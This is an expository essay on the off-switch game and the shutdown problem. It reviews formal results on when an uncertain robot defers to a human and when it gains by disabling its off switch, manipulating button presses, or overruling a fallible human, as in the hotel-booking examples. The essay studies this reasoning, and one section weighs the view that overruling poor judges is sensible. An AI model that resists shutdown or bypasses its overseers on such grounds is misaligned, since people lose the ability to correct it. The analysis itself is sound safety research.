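# The Off-Switch Game with Fallible Humans and Mistaken Robots

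## The off-switch game and what its theorem assumes

The off-switch game is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a human but does not know exactly what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human either approve it or switch the robot off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley introduced the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) to find out when a robot has reason not to disable its off switch. The paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017.

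The first theorem is encouraging. If the human always chooses well, a robot unsure of the human's preferences never loses by asking first, and it gains whenever the action might be either good or bad. The proof takes a few lines. Most later work on the game concerns the theorem's premises, because the result can fail when one of them is false.

### Why a fixed goal is a reason to avoid shutdown

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subordinate "by turning off the power at strategic moments". In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to doubt that this would work. A machine can achieve almost any objective more easily if it is still running, so a capable machine will tend to protect its own operation. Stuart Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the point with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot cannot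 fetch the coffee once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct or a fear of death.

The theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalize this for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects reward. Such models usually represent shutdown as a state that leads only back to itself. As *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains, an agent that enters such a state gives up every other possible future, so shutdown is the best choice only under a rather particular reward function.

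People disagree about how much follows from this. The theorems describe optimal behaviour, and trained systems rarely behave optimally. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also objects that a motive to stay on leads to a motive for catastrophe only under strong extra premises. The off-switch game doesn't need those premises. It starts from the narrower claim, which is hard to dispute, that an agent with a fixed goal often gains by staying on.

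### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the worry into a design problem. They call an agent corrigible if, roughly, it accepts shutdown and correction, does not try to prevent or cause them, and builds only successors that do the same. As a test case they take an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have written down a first attempt at their goals, which may be flawed. The shutdown problem is to find a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that meets five conditions:

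1. It gives the agent reason to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects the agent pursues the goals that the programmers wrote down.

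Making a simple machine shut down when its programmers press a button is trivial. It becomes difficult when the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, persuading the programmers not to press the button, or building a successor without one.

The obvious design rewards the agent for its ordinary work if nobody presses the button and gives it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. But this can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose ordinary work is worth 10 and the chance of a press is one half. The agent can distract the programmers, which cuts that chance to one in ten but lowers the value of its work to 9. If the reward for shutting down is 0, honest work has an expected value of 5 and distraction has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent distracts them. If the reward is 20, honest work has an expected value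 of 15. Misbehaving to raise the chance of a press to nine in ten, again lowering the value of its work to 9, has an expected value of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, so the agent tries to get itself switched off.

A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, because the agent then expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and his co-authors explore this kind of indifference, but acknowledge that none of their proposals meets all five conditions. Another drawback is that an indifferent agent has no reason to use any resources to repair a broken button.

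They also considered making the agent uncertain about its utility function, but found this unconvincing. Their example is an agent instructed to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans. It might be very unsure what satisfies people and investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain only about what fulfils the goal it was given, and the programmers got that goal wrong. The Berkeley group instead proposed making the agent uncertain about what the human actually wants, with the human's own choices as evidence.

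### Assistance games

The framework for this is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced under the name CIRL in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behavior. For example, a robot that watches its owner in the morning can learn that the owner wants coffee. But the designer does not want the robot to start wanting coffee for itself, and a person who silently makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot little.

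An assistance game deals with both difficulties by giving the human and the robot the same reward function, the human's. The reward depends on the state of the world, each player's actions, and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. Both players know the prior distribution of θ, but only the human sees its value. Each player observes the other's actions, so the robot can learn θ from what the human does, and the human has a reason to act informatively.

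In a small example from the same paper, the human and the robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.52, the human slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them. Suppose the robot began by considering every value of θ equally likely and interpreted this choice as ordinary self-interested behaviour. It would conclude only that θ is above one half, estimate it at 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human had instead made one of each, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better by giving up a little reward in the first round to send a clearer signal.

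In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell ties the assistance-game framework to three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of evidence about them. The off-switch game is roughly the smallest assistance game in which shutdown is possible.

### The rules and the first theorem

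The robot is considering a single action, such as making a booking or starting a machine, which has utility U for the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Switching off has utility 0. The robot moves first and has three options: *a*, to act directly, which includes disabling the switch; *w(a)*, to propose the action and wait; or *s*, to switch itself off. The human's decision matters only after *w(a)*.

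| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (act directly) | U | U |
| *w(a)* (propose and wait) | 0 | U |
| *s* (switch off) | 0 | 0 |

A robot that defers chooses *w(a)*, and under the rules it must then abide by the human's answer. So the first of the five conditions above, shutting down when the switch is pressed, holds by construction. The game can test the second and third conditions, whether the robot would rather take the switch out of the human's reach or press it unprompted than defer. The game does not include successors.

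Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action proceed when its utility is U. Acting directly has expected value E[U], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Switching off has value 0. If the robot defers, it collects U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise, which averages out at E[π(U)U]. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of deferring minus the value of the better alternative:

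Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of two differences, so the same quantity can take another form:

Δ = min( E[(1 − π(U))(−U)], E[π(U)U] )

The left-hand term compares deferring with acting directly. The two differ only when the human presses the switch, so the term adds up the harm those presses prevent, minus any benefit they lose. The right-hand term compares deferring with switching off, and equals the average payoff from the actions the human lets through.

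If the human is rational, π(U) is 1 when U is zero or more and 0 when U is negative. The human then presses the switch only on harmful actions, so the left-hand term becomes Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0], the chance of harm times its average size. The human approves only harmless actions, so the right-hand term becomes Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]. Neither term can be negative, so Δ, the smaller of the two, cannot be negative either, which is the first half of the theorem. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, both terms are above zero and so is Δ. Deferring is then strictly better than acting directly or switching off, which is the second half.

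*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Harriet. As far as Robbie knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. The average is 10, so if Robbie had to choose between booking and doing nothing, it would book. If Robbie asks first, there is a 60% chance that Harriet likes the idea, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she says no, in which case the payoff is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking without asking, so Δ is 8. The left-hand term of the formula gives the same answer, because asking has a 40% chance of avoiding an average loss of 20.

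The theorem fixes the sign of Δ but not its size. If Robbie's range ran from 0 to 100, Harriet would have nothing to veto, so asking and booking would both be worth 50 and Δ would be zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot Δ for a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve. It grows with the spread of the curve, shrinks as the average moves away from zero in either direction, and approaches zero as the robot approaches certainty. A robot that is certain the action is good has Δ = −U(1 − π(U)), which is zero if the human never errs and negative if the human might. Such a robot is at best indifferent to its off switch, and any doubt about the human gives it a reason to disable the switch.

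### Free information, and a switch that lightning could press

The authors compare their result to a theorem about the value of information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. The agent can still choose what it would have chosen without the evidence, and sometimes the evidence will reveal a better option. Harriet's answer is free evidence about whether U is positive or negative.

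The analogy is close but imperfect, as Neth points out. Good's agent looks at the evidence and then decides for itself, whereas a robot that defers lets the human decide. This difference doesn't matter if the human is rational, because a robot that heard the human's answer and then chose freely would make the same choice. If the human's answers can mislead, the robot may still benefit from hearing them but do better if it is free to go against them.

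The incentive also depends on the press being evidence about U. Suppose that lightning, or a human flipping a coin, decides whether the robot may proceed, with probability *p* whatever the value of U. Deferring is then worth *p* × E[U]. This is between 0 and E[U], so deferring can never beat the better of switching off, worth 0, and acting directly, worth E[U]. If a fair coin replaced Harriet, asking would be worth 5 to Robbie and booking 10, so Δ would be −5, even though Robbie would be as uncertain as before. Russell states the general rule that when no further evidence about the objective can arrive, an agent may replace its uncertainty with an average and behave as if the average were its goal. Uncertainty therefore gives the robot an incentive to defer only if the human knows something the robot does not and acts on it.

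### The premises

The theorem has eight premises, some stated in the original paper and others built into the set-up. The sections below drop each one in turn.

1. **The robot maximises the human's utility.** It has no goal of its own. Neth adds that it must also maximise expected utility and be certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability, since agents that do otherwise sometimes turn down free information.
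2. **The human judges correctly.** She approves when U is zero or more and presses the switch when it is negative. Once she can err, deferring depends on how far the robot trusts its own judgement and how far it trusts hers, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts it. The original paper has a second theorem for humans who make occasional mistakes.
3. **The robot's prior and its model of the reward are correct.** A prior that rules out harm leaves the robot nothing to gain by asking, and Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the incentive.
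4. **The human's answer tells the robot something new.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.
5. **There is one round.** The robot proposes once and the human answers once, so neither has to think about what today's answer does to tomorrow's question.
6. **Questions are free.** If reaching Harriet cost more than 8, Robbie would book without asking.
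7. **The human is fully informed.** She knows what the action is worth to her and lacks no relevant fact that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, give the robot private information instead.
8. **There is one human.** U is a single number, and nobody else has a claim on what the robot does.

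## How much human error a deferring robot will tolerate

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to school. The toddler might press the switch for no reason, and would struggle to understand a real fault in the car's driving, let alone respond sensibly. The problem is the child's limited reasoning, so the same concern would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

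The first theorem does not cover a person who sometimes makes mistakes when using the switch. Suppose for now that the robot knows exactly how often she makes them and on which kinds of action. It will then defer only while her errors do less harm than its own.

### A human who slips when little is at stake

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors model such a person as *noisily rational*. She chooses the better option more often than the worse one, and her mistakes are more likely when little is at stake. Her chance of letting an action of utility U proceed follows a logistic curve:

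π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

β measures the noise in her choices. When β is zero, she is perfectly rational, and as it grows, her choices approach coin tosses. If β is 4, she misjudges an action worth 1 or −1 about 44% of the time, an action worth 10 or −10 about 8% of the time, and an action worth 40 or −40 less than once in 20,000 times.

For example, a robot might believe its action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting directly then has an expected value of 9 − 1 = 8. If the robot instead defers to a person who errs with probability *e*, the chance that she approves a good action contributes 9(1 − *e*), and the chance that she approves a bad one subtracts *e*. The expected value of deferring is therefore 9 − 10*e*.

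| β | Chance that she errs | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.00 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8.93 | +0.93 |
| 4 | 7.6% | 8.24 | +0.24 |
| 5 | 11.9% | 7.81 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 26.9% | 6.31 | −1.69 |

The robot's incentive to defer changes sign at a β of about 4.55, where the human errs one time in ten. The robot would be wrong just as often if it simply went ahead. The two error rates match at this point because the possible gain and loss are the same size in this example, so only how often each is wrong matters. With unequal stakes, the break-even point moves, sometimes very far.

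### What deferring gains and what it costs

For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors derive a formula that separates the benefit of deferring from its cost. The value of deferring is E[π(U)U], as before. A standard identity for normal distributions, often called Stein's lemma, splits this into two parts:

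E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)]

Here π′ is the slope of the approval curve, or how fast her chance of approving rises as the action gets better. Δ is the value of deferring minus the value of the robot's best alternative. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ, so Δ = σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]). If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π].

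In both cases the quantity multiplying |μ| is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. She may veto an action it would have taken, or approve one it would have dropped. The authors call either event a correction, C, and so arrive at their second theorem:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

The robot would expect to lose |μ|Pr(C) if the human's corrections were unrelated to U. It gains σ²E[π′] because her corrections depend on U. The variance σ² measures how unsure the robot is, and E[π′] is a loose measure of how rational she is. If E[π′] is negative, meaning that on average she becomes less likely to approve as actions improve, then Δ is negative and the robot never defers.

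For a noisily rational human, the slope is π(1 − π)/β. The numerator is the variance of her yes-or-no answer, which is largest when both answers are equally likely. The robot has little reason to ask someone who will almost certainly press the switch whatever it proposes. A large β, which means her answers depend little on the merits of the action, reduces the incentive to ask further.

In the toddler's case μ is well above zero, σ is small and β is very large. As β grows without limit, her chance of approving tends to one half and the slope to zero, so Δ tends to −μ/2 and the car does best to bypass her. If μ were negative, the same noise would lead the robot to switch itself off without asking. A robot defers however noisy she is only if μ is exactly zero, because acting and switching off then have the same expected value and any information from her is a gain.

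Equation 4 of the paper, which gives Δ for a robot that is certain of U, has its two cases swapped. The correct value is −U(1 − π(U)) when the action is good and Uπ(U) when it is bad. In the printed version, neither expression can be negative, so a robot certain of U would never lose by deferring to a fallible human. This contradicts the corollary that the equation is supposed to prove. The proof sketch for the noisy-human theorem contains the same swap, but the theorem itself is correct.

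### Why designers cannot simply add doubt

More uncertainty strengthens a robot's incentive to defer, so a designer might want to make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors examined the drawbacks of doing this. In their model, a designer programs a robot for customers she has not met. She knows roughly how U varies across the customer base, perhaps from market research, and each customer will also supply a noisy estimate of their own U. A robot that combined the two correctly would still have some doubt about U, and the designer can increase that doubt by programming the robot to believe that customers' estimates are noisier than they are.

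A plot of the game's average value to the customer against the robot's uncertainty peaks where that uncertainty equals the uncertainty of the correct calculation. Beyond that point, more uncertainty still raises Δ, but the value falls.

If the human never erred and the robot had only one action to consider, the extra doubt would do no harm, because asking would always be the best move. When the human does err, an over-cautious robot keeps handing her decisions that it would have got right more often by itself. A robot with several possible actions must also choose which one to propose, which it cannot do if it has no idea what the human likes. When the robot had more actions to choose from, securing a given level of Δ meant a greater loss of value. "The Off-Switch Game" suggests that as an AI system's decisions become more complex, it will be harder to give the system an incentive to accept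 oversight.

"The Off-Switch Game" advises designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is difficult to correct and an under-confident one is ineffective. This is reasonable, but it means designers can't freely set the strength of the robot's incentive to defer. If little doubt is warranted and the human's choices are noisy, an accurately programmed robot will bypass her.

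### Five numbers and an error threshold

Bell-shaped beliefs and logistic errors are convenient but often unnatural assumptions. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Tobias Wängberg and his co-authors tried to avoid them. Standard game theory has no place for an irrational player, so they replaced the fallible human with a rational one whose goals are random. With some probability she maximises U, and otherwise she is "anti-rational" and maximises −U. She has only two options, so any mistake means picking the worse one, and a person who errs 10% of the time behaves just like someone with a 10% chance of being anti-rational.

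The robot then needs five numbers:

- *q*, the probability that the action is good (U is zero or more);
- *r*₊, the probability that she judges correctly when it is good;
- *r*₋, the probability that she judges correctly when it is bad;
- *u*₊, the average utility of the action if it is good;
- *u*₋, the average utility of the action if it is bad, which is negative.

Acting directly is worth *qu*₊ + (1 − *q*)*u*₋. If the robot defers, it keeps the good actions that she rightly approves and suffers the bad ones that she wrongly approves, so deferring is worth

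*qr*₊*u*₊ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*₋)*u*₋

Subtracting this from the value of acting shows that acting is better whenever

*q*(1 − *r*₊)*u*₊ + (1 − *q*)*r*₋*u*₋ > 0

The robot bypasses the human when the good actions she would mistakenly block are worth more than the harm she would prevent.

The paper misstates both formulas. The statement of Theorem 9 has *r*₋, the chance that the human is rational, where it should have 1 − *r*₋, the chance that she is anti-rational. As written, it implies that a human who never erred would allow every harmful action, and that deferring to her would be worth no more than acting. The proof directly below the theorem has the right formula. Corollary 10, which compares acting with deferring, has −*r*₊ where it should have 1 − *r*₊. The printed expression can never be positive, which implies that no robot would ever prefer to act.

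The result is also limited because the five numbers are enough only if the human's errors don't depend on how much is at stake, although Wängberg and his co-authors present it as valid for any belief and any pattern of errors. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she always vetoes the small ones and approves the large ones. She is right half the time and the average good action is worth 10, so the formula gives an average value of 5 per good action, when the actual average is 9.5. A noisily rational human errs mostly on small stakes, so the formula understates how good her judgment is. The exact expression, E[π(U)U], avoids this problem, but to use it the robot must know her whole approval curve.

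The simplest case is a human who errs at the same rate, ε, on everything. Let G be the probability-weighted gain from good actions, *qu*₊, and let L be the probability-weighted loss from bad ones, −(1 − *q*)*u*₋, written as a positive number. Acting is worth G − L, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. Deferring beats acting when ε is below L/(G + L), and beats switching off when ε is below G/(G + L). The robot therefore defers only if

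ε < min(G, L) / (G + L)

The robot's incentive to defer is Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L). With no errors, this is the smaller of G and L, as in the first theorem. Each percentage point of error reduces the incentive by 1% of G + L. The threshold is at most one half, which it reaches when G and L are equal and the robot cannot tell whether acting or switching off is better.

### A confident robot tolerates almost no error

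Neth uses a constant error rate to argue that uncertainty about preferences does not guarantee deference. In his example, Robbie again decides whether to book the expensive hotel for Harriet, but is more optimistic than before. Robbie now thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Harriet's answers are always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Robbie asks, but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

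Neth then supposes that Harriet's answer is misleading with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. G is 40.5 and L is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the threshold for ε is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If Robbie thinks there is a 2% chance that her answer is misleading, it books without asking.

For a robot that considers every value between −*x* and *y* equally likely, with *x* smaller than *y*, the threshold is *x*²/(*x*² + *y*²). The threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more optimistic because *x* and *y* are squared.

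| Possible value of the booking | Chance that it is harmful | Highest error rate Robbie tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 30.8% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 0.01% |

In the first row, Robbie would still ask Harriet even if she were wrong three times in ten. In the last row, it would accept at most about one misleading answer in ten thousand. Neth notes that a reader who finds an error rate above 1% too pessimistic can construct a similar example with any rate above zero by making Robbie more confident.

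A robot's tolerance for human error depends on how much harm it expects from acting, which can be large even when it is confident. A robot that is 99% sure of gaining 1 but sees a 1% chance of losing 99 has equal G and L, so it gains by deferring to anyone who judges more accurately than a coin flip. An unlikely disaster can therefore keep a confident robot deferring if the robot gives it enough weight. Neth also borrows Russell's example of a robot about to carry out a plan against climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Neth argues that if the robot is confident in the plan and has some doubt about people's answers, it may go ahead without asking. Under the threshold rule, it would do so only if it also gave little weight to how much people might hate an orange sky, a consideration that a designer could plausibly forget.

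Harriet's answer might mislead Robbie because the line is noisy, which an engineer could perhaps fix. But she might also lie, deceive herself about what she wants, or give a false answer for strategic reasons. Neth argues that it may not be feasible to build robots that ignore these possibilities, and that a robot which assumed people never mislead would be bad at many useful tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another.

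Neth argues separately that some agents would not value the information at all, but here he grants that Robbie does. Robbie would willingly hear Harriet's answer and then decide for itself. If she errs 2% of the time, a refusal raises the probability that she dislikes the hotel from 10% to 84%. Booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, because she would lose only a little if she disliked the hotel and gain a lot if she liked it. Robbie would therefore book whatever she said, so listening to her is worth 40, the same as not asking. Deferring is worth 39.68, because Robbie would have to obey a refusal.

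The same holds for any belief and any pattern of errors. By the formula for Δ, deferring beats acting only if the actions she blocks are harmful on average. So a robot that would otherwise act gains from leaving the switch alone only if a press would persuade it not to act. If it would still want to act after seeing her reach for the switch, it has a reason to disable the switch beforehand.

### When the robot learns from imperfect choices

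The robot's belief about U is simply given in the examples so far. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot forms that belief from data. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it, who then acts. Here the message is the human's past choices. The human in the paper's running example compares risotto recipes that differ only in the amount of butter, and the robot uses her choices to estimate how much she would like any given amount. It can then make a new recipe, stay with the old one, or let her decide.

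The robot's estimate takes the form of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, which is narrow where her choices have settled the matter and wide where they haven't. She chooses imperfectly, both in the data and at the end, because normally distributed noise disturbs her impression of each recipe. The authors find the same pattern as in the original game:

- With a rational human, an uncertain robot always does at least as well by deferring.
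- With an imperfect human, a robot that has no uncertainty never does best by deferring.
- With an imperfect human and an uncertain robot, the answer depends on the amounts of noise and uncertainty.

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to an imperfect human, but not sufficient.

Their formula also makes it possible to see how much the kind of error matters. Let switching off be worth exactly 0, as in the original game, and let τ be the standard deviation of the noise in her comparison. For a normal belief, the value of deferring minus the best alternative becomes

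Δ = (σ²/*s*)φ(μ/*s*) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/*s*), where *s*² = σ² + τ²

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. This is the noisy-human theorem with a slightly different approval curve, which lets us calculate the break-even noise directly. The table does this for three robots whose beliefs have a standard deviation of 1. It compares a human whose error rate is constant with one whose error rate falls as the stakes rise.

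| Average of the robot's belief | Chance of harm | Tolerated error rate, if equal at all stakes | Tolerated error rate on an action worth 0.5, if errors fall with the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7.1% | 28% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.42% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.013% | 6% |

A robot with an average of 2 will not defer to someone whose error rate is 1 in 200 whatever the stakes. It will defer to someone who misjudges one in seven of the actions worth 0.5 but errs less as the stakes rise, because that person almost never vetoes an action worth 2. Neth's constant error rate is therefore close to the worst case. It fits a bad telephone line, which garbles important answers as often as trivial ones, and it may also fit a liar, but it fits a merely careless person less well. Tolerance shrinks in both columns as the robot grows more confident, but much more slowly when errors become rarer at higher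 stakes.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had the robot form its estimate by one of four methods. Three methods tracked uncertainty with varying accuracy and led to fairly similar decisions. The fourth produced a single best guess, as an ordinary neural network would, and a robot using it never deferred. The researchers conclude that being approximately right about uncertainty is much better than ignoring it.

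The paper's second result implies that the single best guess fails, since a robot that treats its guess as the truth can only lose by consulting a noisy human. This is still a useful warning because much machine learning relies on single best guesses. The simulations don't show that a robot tracking uncertainty will defer often enough to be safe. The authors also assume that the robot's prior is correct and common knowledge, which they acknowledge is unlikely in practice.

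If sending a message lowers the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. In the version without random noise, the human has no reason to lie about her preferences, because the robot is trying to maximise her payoff and a false message would make it worse at that. With random noise, the authors find that a misleading message can sometimes raise her payoff in a single round. They expect honesty to be better over many rounds, but have not proved it.

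They also consider it unrealistic that Wängberg and his co-authors model an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility. This hardly matters for a single choice between two options, because this anti-rational human only represents the probability of a mistake. Their other criticism, that the robot in the 2017 model learns nothing about her preferences before it moves, is stronger.

### Options that a person cannot rank

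An apparent mistake may instead reflect a person's inability to say which of two options is better, either because they are too similar to tell apart or because each is better in its own way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* covers both cases.

In the model for options that are too similar, the human can tell two recipes apart only if their utilities differ by more than a fixed amount. Otherwise she selects both, and the payoff from deferring becomes a set of two values, each slightly reduced as a penalty for imprecision. If the robot already knows her utilities and the recipes are too close for her to distinguish, deferring is always worse than deciding by itself. If the robot is uncertain, the result depends on how it compares a set with a single number. Under a cautious rule, it defers only when the lower value in the set is at least as good as its best alternative, while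 under a more generous rule, only the higher value has to be. Two robots with identical beliefs about her could therefore differ on whether to defer.

To handle options that are each better in their own way, the authors give the human several utility functions, such as one for taste and one for health. One option clearly beats another only if it is at least as good on every function and better on at least one. The pattern for a single utility function holds only where there is a clear winner. Otherwise the robot is undecided, and the theory doesn't settle whether it asks the human. The authors expect such a robot to defer more often, since several utilities are harder to estimate than one and leave it more uncertain. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

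In their follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone who must choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the robot. She may pick at random, and so reverse her choice when shown the same pair again. Companies that train language models on human preferences commonly force such choices by showing a person two answers and asking which is better, without letting her say that she cannot compare them.

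Suppose Harriet has to choose repeatedly between a quiet hotel in the hills and a lively one near her sister, and has no ranking of the two. She will sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. She loses nothing either way, but a robot that gives each hotel a single score will treat the reversals as noise. If it fits one noise level to all her answers, it will then trust her less on questions where her judgement is excellent, such as whether she can afford either hotel. This could matter because, under the threshold rule, a small rise in her apparent error rate is enough to make a confident robot stop asking. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting preferences be incomplete, so that "I cannot compare these" counts as an answer. That would remove the error created by the way researchers ask the question, but it would not reduce her real mistakes.

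### Should a robot overrule a poor judge?

One reply is that a robot ought to bypass people who judge badly. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't stop on a motorway because a toddler pressed a button. In Neth's hotel case, Robbie likewise books the hotel because it estimates that booking is best for Harriet. It has good grounds to think that she will like the hotel, and her refusal would too often be a mistake. On this view, the second theorem describes sensible behaviour, and a robot that deferred to everyone would be a worse assistant.

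Neth accepts that Robbie is acting rationally, but objects that the reasoning looks acceptable to an outside observer only if Robbie's prior is reasonable. A robot with a strange prior could be equally confident and treat an equal number of refusals as probable errors while doing something terrible. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and the robot cannot tell which case it is in.

The off-switch game was appealing because designers find it very hard to write a reward function that captures what people want, and a robot that always deferred would spare them from having to get it right. But if people sometimes give misleading answers, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over their preferences, and Neth sees no reason to think that a prior is any easier to specify than a reward function.

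Neth argues that we can't dismiss such failures as rare. A single failure could be catastrophic if the robot's action is irreversible. Misleading signals are also common in ordinary life, and nobody has shown that the failures would be rare. He describes a general dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI systems will defer. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, support a proof but may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions apply more widely but prove little.

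Neth may overstate how hard the prior is to get right. A reward function has to be correct wherever the robot might act on it, whereas deference depends on the prior only through G and L when errors are equally common at all stakes. An unsure designer can therefore lean towards a larger L. But inflating the robot's doubt in this way makes it less useful, and works only for harms the designer has thought of. If she has left a kind of harm out of the prior altogether, the robot will have no reason to ask about that harm and will treat any attempt to stop it as a mistake.

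## Obedience and usefulness when the human gives repeated orders

In Neth's hotel example, Robbie does better by deciding after he hears Harriet's answer than by promising in advance to abide by it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot with this freedom in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). A human gives the robot a series of orders, and it chooses whether to obey each one. It can learn from her earlier orders as well as the latest one. Their motivating example is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child turn on manual mode by accident.

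Suppose for now that the robot's model of the human is correct. The robot knows which things she might care about and how often she makes mistakes, but not what she prefers.

### The supervision setting

In each round the robot has several possible actions. Each action *a* has a list of features, φ(*a*), such as the price of a hotel and its distance from the station. The human has a list of weights, θ, which measure how much she cares about each feature. The reward for an action is the weighted sum θ·φ(*a*). She knows θ, and the robot has only a prior over it. A round then runs as follows:

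1. The human orders one of the actions.
2. The robot updates its estimate of θ using this order and all the earlier ones.
3. The robot carries out an action, which may or may not be the one she ordered.

The robot never observes the reward, so the human's orders are its only evidence about θ. A rational human always orders the best action. A noisily rational human orders action *a* with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(*a*)/β). If β is 2, for example, she is about 2.7 times as likely to order an action as to order one worth 2 less. With only two options, one worth 0, the probability follows the same logistic curve as in the off-switch game.

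Milli and her co-authors first define a general version in which the robot's actions affect the situations it meets later. They then work mostly with a simpler version in which each round is independent of the last, so the robot has no reason to accept a worse result now for a better position later. The human also does not use her orders to teach the robot, as she might in a full assistance game.

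The authors compare robots on two measures. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot carries out the human's order in a given round. The *autonomy advantage*, A, is the expected extra reward the robot earns over one that follows every order:

A = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has an A of zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. Disobedience doesn't guarantee an advantage, since the robot's own choice may be worse than what the human ordered.

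If the robot's model is correct, A never has to be negative, whereas Δ, the incentive to defer, can be. The robot decides after hearing the order, so it can obey whenever it expects no other action to do better.

### The best robot acts on its average estimate

Theorem 1 of the paper describes the best possible robot, which chooses the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far. Since the reward is a weighted sum, the expected reward of an action is φ(*a*)·E[θ | orders], so the robot needs only its average estimate of each weight. The ordered action is one of the candidates, so the robot's choice has an expected reward at least as high, and A is never negative. This is close to Good's theorem on free evidence, because seeing the order doesn't reduce the reward and the robot can still choose any action.

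The guarantee is an average over everyone the robot's prior covers, so some of them can lose a lot even when it holds. Suppose Robbie books train seats for new passengers. Nine in ten prefer a window seat and the rest prefer the aisle. The preferred seat is worth 10 more than the other, and passengers ask for the one they prefer 80% of the time. If a new passenger asks for an aisle seat, there is still a 69% chance she prefers the window, so Robbie books a window seat.

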